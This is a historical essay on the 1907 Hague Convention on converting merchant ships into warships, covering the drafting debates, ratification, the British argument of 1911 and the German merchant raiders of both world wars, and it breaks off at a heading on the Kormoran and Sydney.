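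According to Hull, his auxiliary class covered any merchant ship, belligerent or neutral, that carried marines, troops, munitions, fuel, provisions, drinking water or other naval supplies. It also covered repair ships and dispatch vessels if they had to follow sailing orders that came, directly or indirectly, from a belligerent fleet. Higgins explains this wide definition by noting that a modern fleet that stayed at sea for long, especially one with few coaling stations, could do little without colliers, supply ships and transports.

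Under the proposal, if a neutral steamer sold coal to a fleet, the other side might have been able to treat it as an enemy warship, even though no government had converted it. Hull describes this as a kind of involuntary and unofficial conversion. Opponents argued that the proposal concerned contraband and unneutral service (help that a neutral ship gives to one side), and that unneutral service was not on the conference's programme. Reay withdrew the proposal and said that governments should study the question before the next conference. Until then, the existing principles on "hostile assistance" would apply to such ships.

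Under Reay's definition, a ship's work for a fleet could have been enough to give it military status, but under the articles the conference adopted, a merchant ship gets a warship's rights only when a government takes formal responsibility for it. A private collier that follows a fleet for months and obeys its signals does not become a warship under the convention. Its government has a reason not to convert it if it wants the collier to keep using neutral ports as a merchant ship.

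Reay's definition of the other class, fighting ships, included a funding requirement that the convention lacks. A fighting ship had to fly a recognised flag, have government-authorised officers and crew, and be "armed at the expense of the state for attacking the enemy". Private owners paid for a privateer's guns, so the definition would have tested who armed a ship as well as who commanded it. Reay attached it to a requirement that ships change status only in their own country's ports, which Germany, Russia and France opposed, and neither the definition nor the port requirement reached the final text.

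### Ownership and money

The six articles do not cover who owns the ship, what the state pays the owner, or who gets the prize money. Higgins regarded the terms on which a state obtained its ships as a matter for that state's own law, and thought international law was concerned with the conditions on which a private vessel could claim the privileges that neutrals give to warships.

A government could leave a steamer in private ownership and promise the owner half the value of every ship it captured. The steamer would apparently still meet all six conditions if the government appointed a listed naval officer, put the crew under discipline, raised the naval flag, published the conversion and kept real control of operations. The owner would have the same financial interest in captures as an investor in a privateer.

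The lack of rules on profit and ownership is arguably not a serious gap. Naval crews had long shared in prize money, so a ban on profit from captures would have applied to ordinary warships too. A rule about ownership would have been awkward for Britain, whose contracts let it charter liners instead of buying them. And an owner who cannot direct the ship's cruise has little opportunity to act on his interest in prizes.

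But the last point holds only as far as the state controls the ship. If the captain and the owner both receive a share of the takings, the captain might well choose a merchant ship over a telegraph cable as his target when his orders allow either. Article 1 is the only safeguard against this, and it does not specify how detailed the orders must be. The British subsidy contracts avoided the problem by giving owners no stake in captures, but the convention did not require states to do this.

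In effect, the delegates supplied part of the definition that the Declaration of Paris left out. They held that state command and responsibility separate a warship from a privateer, and that private profit does not turn a warship into a privateer. Higgins wrote that the six rules had "effectually dispelled" any doubt about privateering returning under the guise of volunteer fleets, although he thought the convention did not go very far.

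### Three ships against the conditions

The following table applies the articles to three types of ship. The privateer column follows Kert's account of American practice in the War of 1812. The Prussian column describes the ship planned in the 1870 decree, based on Higgins's summary of its terms, though no such ship ever went to sea. The liner is a British ship under the 1887 subsidy agreements, after the navy called it up in 1914 and put its own officer in command.

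| Condition | American privateer, 1812 | Prussian volunteer ship, 1870 | Subsidised liner, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State authority, control and responsibility | No. The state licensed the ship, but the owners and captain ran the cruise. | Probably yes. The officers and crew joined the navy, though the ship stayed in private hands. | Yes, once the navy has bought or chartered the ship and gives its orders. |
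| 2. External marks of a warship | Not a requirement. The letter of marque proved the ship's status. | Yes. It would have flown the Confederation's war flag. | Yes, when it raises the naval flag. |
| 3. Commissioned commander on the navy's list | No. The letter named the captain, but he did not have to be a naval officer. | Mostly. He held a naval commission, but the terms do not mention the list. | Yes, if the officer is on the list. |
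| 4. Crew under military discipline | Doubtful. The men signed on with the owners, though a state could choose to apply naval punishments to them. | Yes. They swore to the navy's articles of war. | Yes for the naval reservists, who made up half the crew. The navy had to bring the rest under its discipline. |
| 5. Laws and customs of war | Largely yes. The bond and the prize court both enforced good behaviour. | Yes in principle. | Yes in principle. |
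| 6. Conversion on the list of warships | No. Customs officials issued the licence, and it did not make the ship part of the navy. | The terms do not mention it. | Yes, but with no fixed deadline. |

The privateer clearly meets only the fifth condition, which has the least to do with who is in charge. The Prussian ship comes close to meeting all six, and the doubts concern lists that a ministry could have corrected quickly. This supports the British Law Officers' favourable opinion of the scheme.

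A liner's legal status depends on what the navy does after calling it up. A liner with a subsidy contract but no naval commander, naval flag or place on the list of warships is still a merchant ship, so two identical liners from the same company can have different rights on the same day.

### Which states the convention bound

Article 7 severely limits the conditions above. The convention applies only between the states that are parties to it, and "only if all the belligerents are parties". If one state in a war has not joined, the treaty does not bind any of the others, even in their dealings with each other. Clauses like this protected a party from having to follow rules that one of its enemies could ignore, but they also meant that a single small state could release all the great powers in a war from the treaty by entering it as a non-party.

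Hull records the final vote as thirty-two states in favour, one reservation, nine abstentions and two absences. Several abstainers signed anyway. According to Higgins, the only states at the conference that did not sign were the United States, China, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Uruguay. Spain and Mexico announced before voting that they now accepted the Declaration of Paris.

Signing the convention created no legal obligation, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Hague Convention (VII) of 1907* (1915) pointed out. States also had to ratify it. Britain, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary were among the first to ratify, on 27 November 1909, and the convention came into force sixty days later, on 26 January 1910. France followed in October 1910 and Japan in December 1911. By the outbreak of war in 1914, twenty-three signatories had ratified, and Nicaragua and Liberia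 had joined without signing.

Sixteen signatories had not ratified, including Italy, Greece, Bulgaria, Turkey, Serbia and Montenegro, so the convention did not apply as a treaty to the war between Italy and Turkey in 1911 and 1912 or to the Balkan Wars that followed. The five great powers that went to war in the summer of 1914 had all ratified. But Serbia was a belligerent from the first day, and Montenegro joined within days. Although Serbia had no coast, its failure to ratify was enough under article 7 to release the British and German navies from the treaty.

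This probably mattered less than one might expect, because the committee had limited itself to rules that states generally accepted already. A government could therefore follow them, or hold an enemy to them, as customary law. Later treaties also borrowed the conditions, and states kept joining the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the conversion of merchant ships into war-ships* lists China in May 1917 and Belarus, as a successor state, in 1962. lagen.nu now lists 75 parties.

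Turkey signed with a reservation. Its government did "not engage to recognize as vessels of war" ships that were in its waters or on the high seas under a merchant flag and changed status at the opening of hostilities. Hull attributes Turkey's earlier reservation, made at the vote, to its delegates' lack of instructions, but the wording of the one made at signing looks deliberate. Turkey controlled the straits through which the *Peterburg* and *Smolensk* had passed as merchant ships, so it had good reason not to recognise later ships that converted after doing the same. The reservation had little practical effect before 1914 because Turkey had not ratified the convention.

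The United States took part in the debates and then refused to sign. General Horace Porter told the committee, for the American delegation, that the rules concerned only the states that had signed the Declaration of Paris. The United States had not signed it because it did not make private property at sea inviolable, which was essentially the position Marcy had taken in 1856. Porter implied that a state still legally entitled to license privateers did not need a test for telling converted ships from privateers.

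The argument is consistent on privateering, but it overlooks neutral shipping. American merchant captains needed to know who was entitled to stop them in other countries' wars, whatever their own government thought about letters of marque. The delegation also acted as though the subject concerned it, since it had supported the attempt to restrict where ships could convert. The better explanation is probably the bargain that the United States had been seeking for fifty years. Crawford writes that Congress had no particular wish to keep the power to license privateers, and that the United States stayed out because it wanted to tie any such agreement to a wider reform.

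In *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, President Roosevelt (1908) sent the Senate the Hague agreements his delegates had signed. In an accompanying letter, Secretary of State Elihu Root mentioned two further conventions that the delegates had not signed and to which adherence was "not now recommended". Root did not name them, but the convention on converted ships is missing from his list of signed agreements. Congress approved no agreement renouncing privateering until 1961, and even then, according to Crawford, only by implication.

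## Where and for how long a ship could change status

The delegates at The Hague did not settle where a merchant ship could become a warship or how long it then had to remain one. In the preamble to the *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships*, published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the states admit that they could not agree whether conversion could take place on the high seas, the waters outside any state's territory. The place of conversion therefore "remains outside the scope of this agreement". No article covers how long a conversion lasts.

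### A liner in a neutral port

Suppose a belligerent's fast liner is far from home when war breaks out and puts into a neutral port as a merchant ship. Under Hague Convention XIII, also agreed in 1907, a warship in the same port could stay for only 24 hours unless local law set a different limit. It could normally take on only enough coal to reach the nearest port in its own country, and it could not coal again in that neutral's ports for three months. The liner faces none of these limits, so it can stay for a week, fill its bunkers and do the same at the next neutral port on its route.

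A liner leaves territorial waters and lowers its merchant flag. A naval officer travelling as a passenger takes command, the crew bring up guns from the hold, and the ship raises the naval flag. If its government takes the remaining steps, the ship can meet all six conditions of Hague Convention VII. It may then stop and search neutral merchant ships, including any that were beside it in harbour the day before.

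The neutral port has in effect fuelled a warship, and the liner's enemy will probably complain to the neutral government. The *Peterburg* and *Smolensk* did something similar in 1904, when they passed through the Turkish straits as merchant ships and then became warships. The liner could also reverse the change when its coal ran low, lowering the naval flag and entering another neutral port as a merchant ship. The limits on warships might then never apply to it.

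### The case for home ports and the case against

The British delegation proposed Lord Reay's definition of a fighting ship, under which a merchant ship could become a warship only before it left a port of its own country, and could stop being one only after it returned to such a port. *Merchantmen as Warships*, a press report sent from The Hague in July 1907, described the proposal as aimed at Russia's volunteer fleet. The Dutch delegate supported the proposal. The American and Japanese delegates did too, provided that ports and waters under the converting state's military occupation also counted.

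According to Higgins, Reay's main argument was that neutrals are entitled to know which ships are warships, because warships have the right to search neutral ships. If any steamer that had left a neutral port as a merchant ship could suddenly reappear as a cruiser, there would be "regrettable incidents". The most likely incident is that a captain doubts the steamer signalling to him is a warship, refuses to stop, and comes under fire.

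Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, later set out the practical objections in a letter to the Earl of Desart, who was to lead the British delegation at a naval conference in London. Hansard (1911) dates the letter to 1 December 1908. Grey objected that the captain of a suitable merchant ship could seize enemy or neutral vessels without warning, and that such a ship could go from one neutral port to another with the privileges of a merchant ship until it reached the most convenient place to convert.

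Germany, Russia and France replied that no rule forbade conversion at sea. Many states had laws that let them use their citizens' private property in war, and a state could exercise this power both in its own territory and on the high seas, where no single power had jurisdiction. Britain began from a similar premise, calling conversion an act of sovereignty, according to the United Press Association, but concluded that it could take place only at home. The three powers had the stronger argument. A state already had authority over ships under its flag on the high seas, and it is hard to see why that authority should not have included taking one of them into the navy.

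They also pointed out, awkwardly for Britain, that a warship that captured a suitable enemy merchantman at sea could put an officer and crew aboard and use it as a warship straight away. They argued that a warship could therefore do the same with a merchant ship of its own country that it met at sea. German warships did this in 1914. Desart (1910), in *Notes by the Earl of Desart Respecting the Declaration of London*, conceded much of this. He had found no case in which Britain commissioned one of its own merchant ships on the high seas, but he knew of cases in which the Royal Navy had turned captured ships into warships at sea. He also accepted that Britain was asking for a new rule, and he doubted that even British prize courts would reject the right to convert at sea.

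The example of the captured ship seriously weakens Reay's argument, because a neutral captain would have no more warning of a commissioned prize than of a commissioned liner. But it doesn't answer Grey's second objection, because an enemy merchantman had not been using neutral ports on the captor's behalf before its capture, whereas the liner had been collecting coal there for its own later cruise. Britain's better argument was therefore the one about ports. Louis Renault, for France, agreed that a ship must not convert in neutral ports or waters, but that left the liner free to sail a few miles out and convert there.

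Both positions also suited the states that held them. Britain had ports on every ocean, so a rule confining conversion to national ports would hardly have restricted it. Germany had few, and in a war with Britain its liners would have had trouble reaching them. Higgins blamed the failure to agree on the "conflict of political interests", and that seems right.

### The Italian compromise

Count Tornielli, for Italy, proposed a rule between the two positions. A ship that left its own country's waters after hostilities began could not convert on the high seas or in another state's waters, but one that had left before the war could still convert at sea. His colleague Fusinato argued that a merchant ship abused neutral hospitality if it used its commercial status to enter a neutral port and then dropped that status on reaching the open sea.

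The distinction makes some sense, because a ship that sailed during the war could have converted before leaving and had little excuse for doing so later, while a ship already at sea when the war began had no such chance. A neutral government could also have checked the sailing date fairly easily from port records.

However, the compromise did not cover the case that worried Britain most. The liner in the example was abroad when war broke out, as was the vessel described in Grey's letter, so the Italian rule would have let it coal in neutral ports as a merchant ship and then convert. The rule would mainly have stopped ships from leaving home under a merchant flag in wartime in order to convert later. That was already risky for a country with a weaker navy, because the enemy could capture its merchant ships too. Britain still voted for the proposal, presumably because it preferred a partial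 rule to none.

The drafting committee, a subgroup of the full committee, approved the Italian proposal by nine votes to seven. Great Britain, the United States, Belgium, Brazil, Italy, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden voted for it. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Argentina, Chile, France, Russia and Serbia voted against it. Taranaki Daily News' *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported the result under a headline saying that conversion was not permissible on the high seas. This was premature, because the three powers that most wanted the right to convert at sea had all voted against the proposal. A rule without them would have bound only states already willing to accept it, so the committee left the subject out.

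Higgins thought the Italian proposal was consistent with principle and regretted the outcome. He was also troubled that the delegates were not unanimous even about conversion in neutral waters, which he thought violated every principle of neutrality.

### Returning to merchant status

Austria-Hungary voted against the Italian compromise and had its own proposal, under which a ship that had become a warship would have to remain one until the end of the war. The Mexican delegate supported this. The United Press Association reported that the purpose was to prevent "naval hermaphroditism". Higgins describes the manoeuvre the Austrians had in mind, in which a converted cruiser enters a neutral port as a warship, leaves, drops its warship status at sea, and returns a few hours later as a merchantman with a merchantman's privileges. The Japanese delegate pointed out that if a ship could become a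 warship on the high seas, it could equally stop being one there.

The Austrian rule would have worked even if conversion at sea remained lawful. The liner could still have coaled as a merchant ship before it converted, but every neutral port would then have treated it as a warship for the rest of the war, so it could not have repeated the abuse. However, a navy that found a converted liner unsuitable could not have returned it to ordinary trade until peace came, which would have been unattractive to a government that chartered ships from commercial lines. Reay's rule was more flexible because it allowed a ship to go back to trading once it had come home.

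Because the committee could not agree on where a ship could be converted, it decided to leave open how long the conversion would last as well. Higgins believed that the Italian and Austrian proposals, combined with the six conditions, would have been a valuable addition to international law.

The powers tried again at the London Naval Conference, held from December 1908 to February 1909. Britain had called it to agree on rules for a planned International Prize Court, which would hear appeals from national prize courts. The resulting Declaration of London covered blockade, contraband and related subjects, but not conversion. The delegates agreed that ending the uncertainty would be a great advantage, but the states that claimed an unrestricted right to convert at sea "refused to make any concessions", and the British delegation would not admit that the right existed.

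Desart mentions the idea of allowing conversion at sea only for ships that a state had named in peacetime as potential warships. This would have largely solved the neutrals' problem, because a harbour master could have checked a steamer against the list before selling it coal. But a published list would also have shown an enemy which liners to watch, and this may be why the other powers would not consider it.

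The delegates made more progress on reconversion. At one point they seemed able to agree on a rule to stop a warship, usually a recently converted one, from "doffing its character" to refit or take on supplies in a neutral port without the usual limits. They recognised that such a change would put the neutral government in a delicate position, but they dropped the idea because it seemed very difficult to settle a secondary part of the question with no hope of settling the whole. That was a poor reason, because a ban on changing back would have helped neutral ports wherever the law allowed ships to convert in the first place.

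### The argument of 1911

To ratify the Declaration of London and join the Prize Court, the British government needed Parliament to pass a Naval Prize Bill. Critics of the Declaration worried most about food supplies and the sinking of neutral ships. Their third main complaint was its silence on conversion, which several called the return of privateering.

Wilson (1911), in *Declaration of London*, a review that the *Southland Times* reprinted from the *Daily Mail*, argued that Britain had made immense sacrifices in 1856 to abolish privateering and was now leaving the way open for its return. Germany, Wilson wrote, would be able to turn a merchant ship into a warship by "a mere production of paper and bunting". Lord Desborough told the House of Lords on 8 March that there were attempts to revive privateering "in a worse form than has ever been experienced" (Hansard, 1911). He said that Britain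 owned about half of the world's carrying trade but had only 27 cruisers free to protect it, and he believed that none between Vancouver and Cape Horn could handle fast converted liners. The Spectator (1911) reported in June that 102 admirals had signed a memorial against the Declaration. One of them, Lord Charles Beresford, complained that it did not forbid a revival of privateering. In the Commons on 29 June, the Conservative George Wyndham described conversion on the high seas and added, "In the past that was called privateering" (Hansard, 1911).

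Wyndham's statement was historically inaccurate, since privateers sailed under private control, but the critics were right that the effects could be similar. Merchant ships would again face raiders that had recently been ordinary traders and could appear on any route without warning.

Desart, who had negotiated the Declaration's text and signed its defence, accepted that conversion at sea might have serious consequences that had "something in common" with those of privateering. But he wrote that the Declaration had not legalised anything, because it only recorded that the powers disagreed. He also pointed out that the 1907 convention gave a converted ship the character and obligations of a warship.

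This is a good reply to the charge of privateering in the strict sense, but it leaves out what a ship did before it raised the naval flag, as in the *Peterburg* case. Desart suggested a partial remedy. A belligerent's representatives in neutral ports could watch for enemy merchant ships that looked suitable for raiding, and ask the neutral government to detain any that it had evidence against, so that its port did not become a base of operations. He admitted that the ship's own government would press the neutral just as hard to release it.

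The dominions, the self-governing parts of the British Empire, had particular reason to worry because they were far from the main British fleet. At the Imperial Conference in London on 1 June, the Australian minister Batchelor said that nothing was likely to worry Australia more than a power to turn merchantmen into warships "by merely hauling down one flag and putting up another". The minutes, printed as *Declaration of London* (1911), show that he asked Grey whether there was any reasonable chance of agreement on conversion. Grey replied, "It was tried, and it failed," but thought this no reason to give up the Declaration's other advantages. The next day the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, conceded that the result on conversion was not satisfactory, but said that Britain could keep pressing for a better rule after ratifying. The conference approved ratification, with Australia abstaining.

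*Declaration of London* reports that Grey also told the conference that Germany had been the chief opponent and that Britain had been "in a small minority". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Hague vote, which Britain's side won, and it conflicts with Desborough's account, in which seven of the ten powers at the London conference opposed conversion at sea. Desborough's seven included Austria-Hungary, which had voted with Germany in 1907, so his list may not be reliable either. Perhaps Grey meant that few other governments cared enough to insist on the point.

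MPs also disputed who would settle the open question. On 19 June the Conservative lawyer Butcher asked whether the new Prize Court would decide it according to the majority's idea of justice and equity. According to Hansard (1911), the government's spokesman answered that he could not deal with the matter in less than ten minutes. Wyndham predicted that the court would interpret the Declaration's silence against Britain, since the powers had considered the British view and not adopted it.

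The government eventually answered that the court would matter little in a war Britain was fighting. The Auckland Star's *Laws of Naval War* (1911) reports that Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, said Britain would be as free to deal with merchantmen converted at sea as it had been before signing. Grey explained in November that the court could hear appeals from neutral owners but not disputes between two belligerents (Hansard, 1911). How Britain treated enemy ships converted at sea would not depend "on the consent of other nations at all".

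This preserved Britain's freedom of action, but it also meant that one ship could have two legal statuses at once. The Prize Court might uphold a converted liner's seizure of a Dutch cargo because the liner was a warship, while the British navy denied that it was one. Neither minister explained what denying belligerent rights would mean for the liner's crew. Hunt, a member of Parliament, called such ships "converted pirate vessels", but Grey did not take up the phrase. Britain would probably have hesitated to treat enemy sailors as pirates, because the enemy held, or soon would hold, British sailors.

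In August a House of Commons committee rejected an amendment to the bill on ships converted without notice, according to the New Zealand Times' *Naval Prize Bill* (1911). The House of Lords rejected the bill in December by 145 votes to 53 (The Spectator, 1911). Britain did not ratify the Declaration, and the law on conversion at sea remained as uncertain as it had been in 1904.

Governments had no firm idea of how many ships might convert. In September 1911 an Australian member of Parliament, Kelly, asked how many foreign merchant ships trading with Australia carried guns or gun mountings. The defence department had no information, according to Hansard's *Armed Foreign Merchantmen* (1911). In January 1913 Sir J. D. Rees claimed in the Commons that the 1907 convention had given Germany the privilege of adding 128 converted merchant ships to its fleet in wartime, 45 of them over 10,000 tons.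 The Admiralty's spokesman accepted neither the figures nor Rees's account of the convention (Hansard, 1913). Rees was wrong about the convention, which left Germany's claim to convert ships at sea unchanged.

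## What converted cruisers did in the two world wars

In August 1914, the German navy had a list of thirteen fast passenger liners to convert into cruisers and seven other steamers to supply them, far fewer than the 128 ships that Rees had warned of. Only four of the thirteen went raiding. Germany did better later in the war, and again from 1940, with slower freighters that passed for ordinary merchant ships.

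### The liners of 1914

Britain blockaded the German ports as soon as it entered the war, which took the German navy by surprise. Six of the thirteen liners were at home. The navy took over three, returned two to their owners as unsuitable, and sent the third, the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, out through the blockade. The other seven were at sea or in foreign harbours, far from the guns the navy had stored for them, and neutral governments were wary of letting them convert in port. Four of the seven never met a German warship and got stuck in neutral harbours.

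The remaining three got their guns from German warships abroad. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* got its guns from the cruiser *Karlsruhe* in the Atlantic, and the *Cap Trafalgar* from the gunboat *Eber* off Brazil. The *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* sailed to Tsingtau, the German naval base in China, and took the guns of two gunboats there. So two of the four raiding liners became warships at sea, a right Germany had claimed and Britain had denied.

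The navy also converted two ships that were not on its list. The *Berlin*, a liner under repair at Bremerhaven, went out once as a minelayer, and its mines sank the British battleship *Audacious*. The cruiser *Emden* captured the Russian liner *Ryazan*, which Russia had itself planned to convert, and sent it to Tsingtau, where it became the *Cormoran*.

The *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* sank three ships before the British cruiser *Highflyer* sank it off Río de Oro, on the coast of Spanish West Africa. The *Cap Trafalgar* took no ships. Its crew had altered it to look more like the British liner *Carmania*, and in September the real *Carmania*, by then also a converted cruiser, found it near the island of Trindade and sank it. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* took thirteen ships in eight months, and the *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* took eleven. Both ended their cruises at Newport News, Virginia, in the spring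 of 1915, where the United States interned them, preventing the ships and their crews from returning to the war.

Under the home-port rule that the American delegates had supported in 1907, the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* was still a merchant ship. The United States nevertheless treated it as a warship, which hardly helped Germany, since a merchant ship could have taken on coal and left. Warship status brought burdens as well as rights, and a neutral that wanted to avoid trouble had good reason to accept a raider's naval flag as proof of its status.

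### Freighters in disguise

A large liner burned a lot of coal and was easy to recognise. In 1915 the German navy began fitting out ordinary freighters instead, choosing them for their range and relying on disguise to protect them. The first, the *Meteor*, laid mines and attacked shipping in the White Sea.

On its second voyage, on 8 August 1915, the *Meteor* torpedoed the *Ramsey*, a British armed steamer that had approached to inspect it in the Moray Firth, off Scotland. According to the British Admiralty's *Actions with Enemy Disguised Raiders 1940-1941* (1942), a staff history written for naval officers, the British commander-in-chief, Admiral Jellicoe, then ordered his ships to approach suspicious vessels from behind and to one side, out of the line of any torpedo. The master of the suspected ship was to bring his papers across in his own boat, so German disguises also made extra work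 for genuine merchant captains.

The *Möwe* was the most successful of the freighters. On its first cruise, in the winter of 1915–16, it took fifteen ships of about 50,000 gross tons (a measure of the space inside a merchant ship) and returned home. In August 1916 it took one more off Norway while using the name *Vineta* to confuse Allied intelligence, and that winter it captured twenty-five in the Atlantic. The *Wolf* left in November 1916 and stayed out for fifteen months. It sank fourteen ships around South Africa and Australia and in the Indian Ocean, and its mines destroyed fifteen more.

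Both ships relied partly on coal and stores taken from the ships they captured. Some captured ships also became warships. The *Möwe* armed one prize as the auxiliary *Geier* and sent another to Germany, where the navy turned it into the raider *Leopard*. The *Wolf* fitted out a prize as the minelayer *Iltis*. Germany, Russia and France had pointed to this practice at The Hague when they defended conversion at sea.

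Neutral ports could give a belligerent's warships very little coal, which is probably why Germany used a fully rigged sailing ship with auxiliary motors, the *Seeadler*, as a raider. It left Germany in December 1916, sank thirteen ships and ran onto a reef in the South Pacific after eight months.

| Ship | Where it became a warship | Merchant ships taken | How its raiding ended |
|---|---|---|---|
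| *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* | Germany | 3 | The *Highflyer* sank it, August 1914 |
| *Cap Trafalgar* | At sea off Brazil | None | The *Carmania* sank it, September 1914 |
| *Kronprinz Wilhelm* | At sea in the Atlantic | 13 | The United States interned it, April 1915 |
| *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* | Tsingtau | 11 | The United States interned it, March 1915 |
| *Cormoran* | Tsingtau | None | The United States interned it at Guam |
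| *Berlin* | Germany | None, but its mines sank a battleship | Norway interned it |
| *Möwe* | Germany | 41 in three cruises | It returned to Germany |
| *Wolf* | Germany | 14, and its mines sank 15 more | It returned to Germany |
| *Seeadler* | Germany | 13 | It ran onto a reef |

Several other freighters achieved little. An earlier *Wolf* ran aground while setting out in February 1916. In the same month the *Greif* met the British converted liner *Alcantara* in the North Sea and torpedoed it, but the *Alcantara* sank the *Greif* before going down. British blockade ships caught the *Leopard* in March 1917 and sank it with everyone aboard.

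The Admiralty counted ten German armed merchant raiders in the First World War. Four sank in action, three were interned, one was wrecked and two returned to Germany. The Admiralty's list evidently leaves out the *Meteor* and either the *Berlin* or the *Cormoran*.

### The *Appam*

The freighters rarely needed neutral ports for themselves, but in January 1916 the *Möwe*'s captain tried to use one to store a prize. The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Steamship Appam* (1917). On 15 January the *Möwe* stopped the *Appam*, a British steamer of 7,800 tons bound from West Africa to Liverpool with 170 passengers, a cargo of cocoa beans, palm oil and tin, and sixteen boxes of coin. German sailors slung bombs over its bow and stern. Their senior officer told the *Appam*'s chief engineer that the engineer was now a member of the German navy and would be killed if he disobeyed.

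The captain put a reserve lieutenant named Berg in command, moved about 150 prisoners from other captured ships aboard, and gave Berg written orders to take the *Appam* to the nearest American harbour "and there to lay up". Madeira was 130 miles away, but Berg steamed about 3,000 miles to Hampton Roads, Virginia, and arrived on 31 January with the ship in good order and plenty of provisions.

Germany now had to decide how to classify the ship. If it was a warship, port authorities would apply the usual time limit and then intern it. The German government therefore told the State Department that the "Appam is not an auxiliary cruiser but a prize". It relied on a 1799 treaty between Prussia and the United States, which it read as allowing prizes to stay indefinitely. In court, however, Germany's lawyers argued that capture had made the *Appam* German state property, and therefore entitled to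 a public ship's immunity.

The British owners sued to get the ship back, and the master sued for the cargo. The federal district court in Virginia ruled for them, and the Supreme Court agreed on 6 March 1917, a month before the United States entered the war. The justices held that under the general law of neutrality, a captor could bring a prize into an American port to escape bad weather, make repairs or take on fuel and food, but then had to leave, and that keeping a prize there indefinitely was a breach of neutrality. They reasoned that if the United States allowed this, its harbours might fill up with captured ships.

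The justices also read the treaty narrowly. It covered warships that came in with their prizes and could take them out again, but the *Appam* had come in alone. Berg also had too few men to sail the ship out, and recruiting more in the United States would have broken neutrality again. The justices quickly rejected the claim that the *Appam* was a public ship, finding that Germany had brought it in as a prize. They held that the breach of neutrality gave American courts the power to return it to its owners.

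Hague Convention XIII had a rule on bringing prizes into neutral ports, but Britain had not ratified it, so it did not bind anyone as a treaty in the First World War. The U.S. Supreme Court still found it persuasive as evidence of American policy. The United States had accepted the articles that restricted prizes to short emergency visits, and had refused the article that would have let neutrals hold prizes while a prize court decided their fate. The State Department had taken much the same position with the German ambassador in 1916, although it denied ever having said that the *Appam*'s arrival was itself a breach.

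The justices did not question the *Möwe*'s right to capture the *Appam*. A neutral in this position did not need to decide whether a converted freighter was a proper warship, because it could control what the captor did in its harbour. That worked only because Germany needed the harbour for the *Appam*. The *Möwe* sank or sent home most of its other prizes.

### The raiders of 1940 to 1943

The raiders of the Second World War followed the pattern of the *Möwe* and the *Wolf*. They were mostly freighters of about 8,000 tons, with six old 5.9-inch guns behind false plating, torpedo tubes, mines and one or two small seaplanes. According to Hansard (1953), the Allies identified fifteen enemy raiders converted from merchant ships, ten of them German, two Italian and three Japanese.

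| Raider | Cruise | Ships taken | Gross tons | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantis* | March 1940 to November 1941 | 22 | about 146,000 | The British cruiser *Devonshire* sank it |
| *Orion* | April 1940 to August 1941 | about 10 | about 60,000 | It reached occupied France |
| *Widder* | May to October 1940 | 10 | 58,644 | It reached occupied France |
| *Thor*, first cruise | June 1940 to April 1941 | 12 | 96,546 | It returned to Germany |
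| *Pinguin* | June 1940 to May 1941 | 32 | 154,619 | The British cruiser *Cornwall* sank it |
| *Komet* | July 1940 to November 1941 | 7 | 41,568 | It returned to Germany |
| *Kormoran* | December 1940 to November 1941 | 11 | about 68,000 | Its crew scuttled it after a battle |
| *Thor*, second cruise | January to October 1942 | 10 | 56,037 | It reached Japan, where fire destroyed it |
| *Michel*, two cruises | March 1942 to October 1943 | 18 | about 122,000 | The American submarine *Tarpon* sank it |
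| *Stier* | May to September 1942 | 4 | 29,406 | An American merchant ship sank it |

The *Thor*'s first total includes the *Voltaire*, a British converted liner. Authors also differ on how to divide up shared victims and ships lost to mines, so the columns do not add up exactly to the official totals.

The tenth German raider, the *Togo*, never began a cruise. HyperWar's *German Armed Merchant Raiders 1942-1943*, a table from the British official history, records that it turned back after aircraft damaged it in the English Channel in February 1943. The *Komet* had sunk there four months earlier while setting out on its second cruise. By then the Allies watched the route out so closely that reaching the ocean had become the hardest part of the voyage.

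Neutral harbour rules constrained these ships less than they had constrained the liners of 1914. After June 1940 a raider could run for the French Atlantic coast. It could also refuel from German tankers and supply ships, which, as merchant ships, could use neutral ports that a raider had to avoid. In July 1940, for example, the Admiralty learned that the German tanker *Rekum* had left Tenerife, in neutral Spain, and thought it very probably meant to refuel a raider. The Soviet Union, then neutral in Germany's war with Britain, had its icebreakers lead the raider *Komet* along the north coast of Siberia to the Pacific.

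Few merchant ships could fight back. The U.S. Navy's *German Surface Raiders* (1946) lists six armed American merchant ships known to have met raiders. The raiders sank all six, though one of the six, the *Stephen Hopkins*, also sank the raider *Stier*.

Germany's allies achieved little with their raiders. Japan's three took five ships totalling 36,667 tons, according to Hansard. One of the three raiders, the *Hokoku Maru*, sank in November 1942 while fighting a small Indian warship and a Dutch tanker. Italy's two raiders, the *Ramb I* and the *Ramb II*, sank nothing.

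### False flags

By long custom, a warship may approach another ship under a false flag if it hoists its own before opening fire. Article 2 of Hague Convention VII sets no time for showing a ship's naval marks. A German raider captain could therefore sail for months as a Dutch or Norwegian freighter, raise the German naval ensign just before opening fire, and reasonably claim to have kept both rules. Britain was in a poor position to object because it had used its own disguised warships, the Q-ships, to lure submarines into range during the First World War.

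The Admiralty's history describes one such encounter from the other side. On 27 February 1941 the cruiser *Leander* sighted a freighter, the Italian *Ramb I*, in the Indian Ocean and ordered it to show its colours. After four minutes the *Ramb I* hoisted the British merchant flag. Five minutes after a further request it hoisted signal letters that were on no British list, and it did not answer the secret challenge. When the *Leander* ordered it to stop, the *Ramb I* raised an Italian flag and began to train its guns, and three minutes later it opened fire. Five salvos from the *Leander* set it alight, and the crew abandoned ship.

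The *Leander*'s captain reported that the *Ramb I* flew the Italian merchant ensign, but his commander-in-chief wrote that it was the naval one. A merchant ensign would have shown the ship's nationality but not that it was a warship, so if the captain was right, the *Ramb I* opened fire without the mark that article 2 requires. Nobody seems to have pursued the point, perhaps because the ship sank within the hour.

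### The *Kormoran* and the *Sydney*

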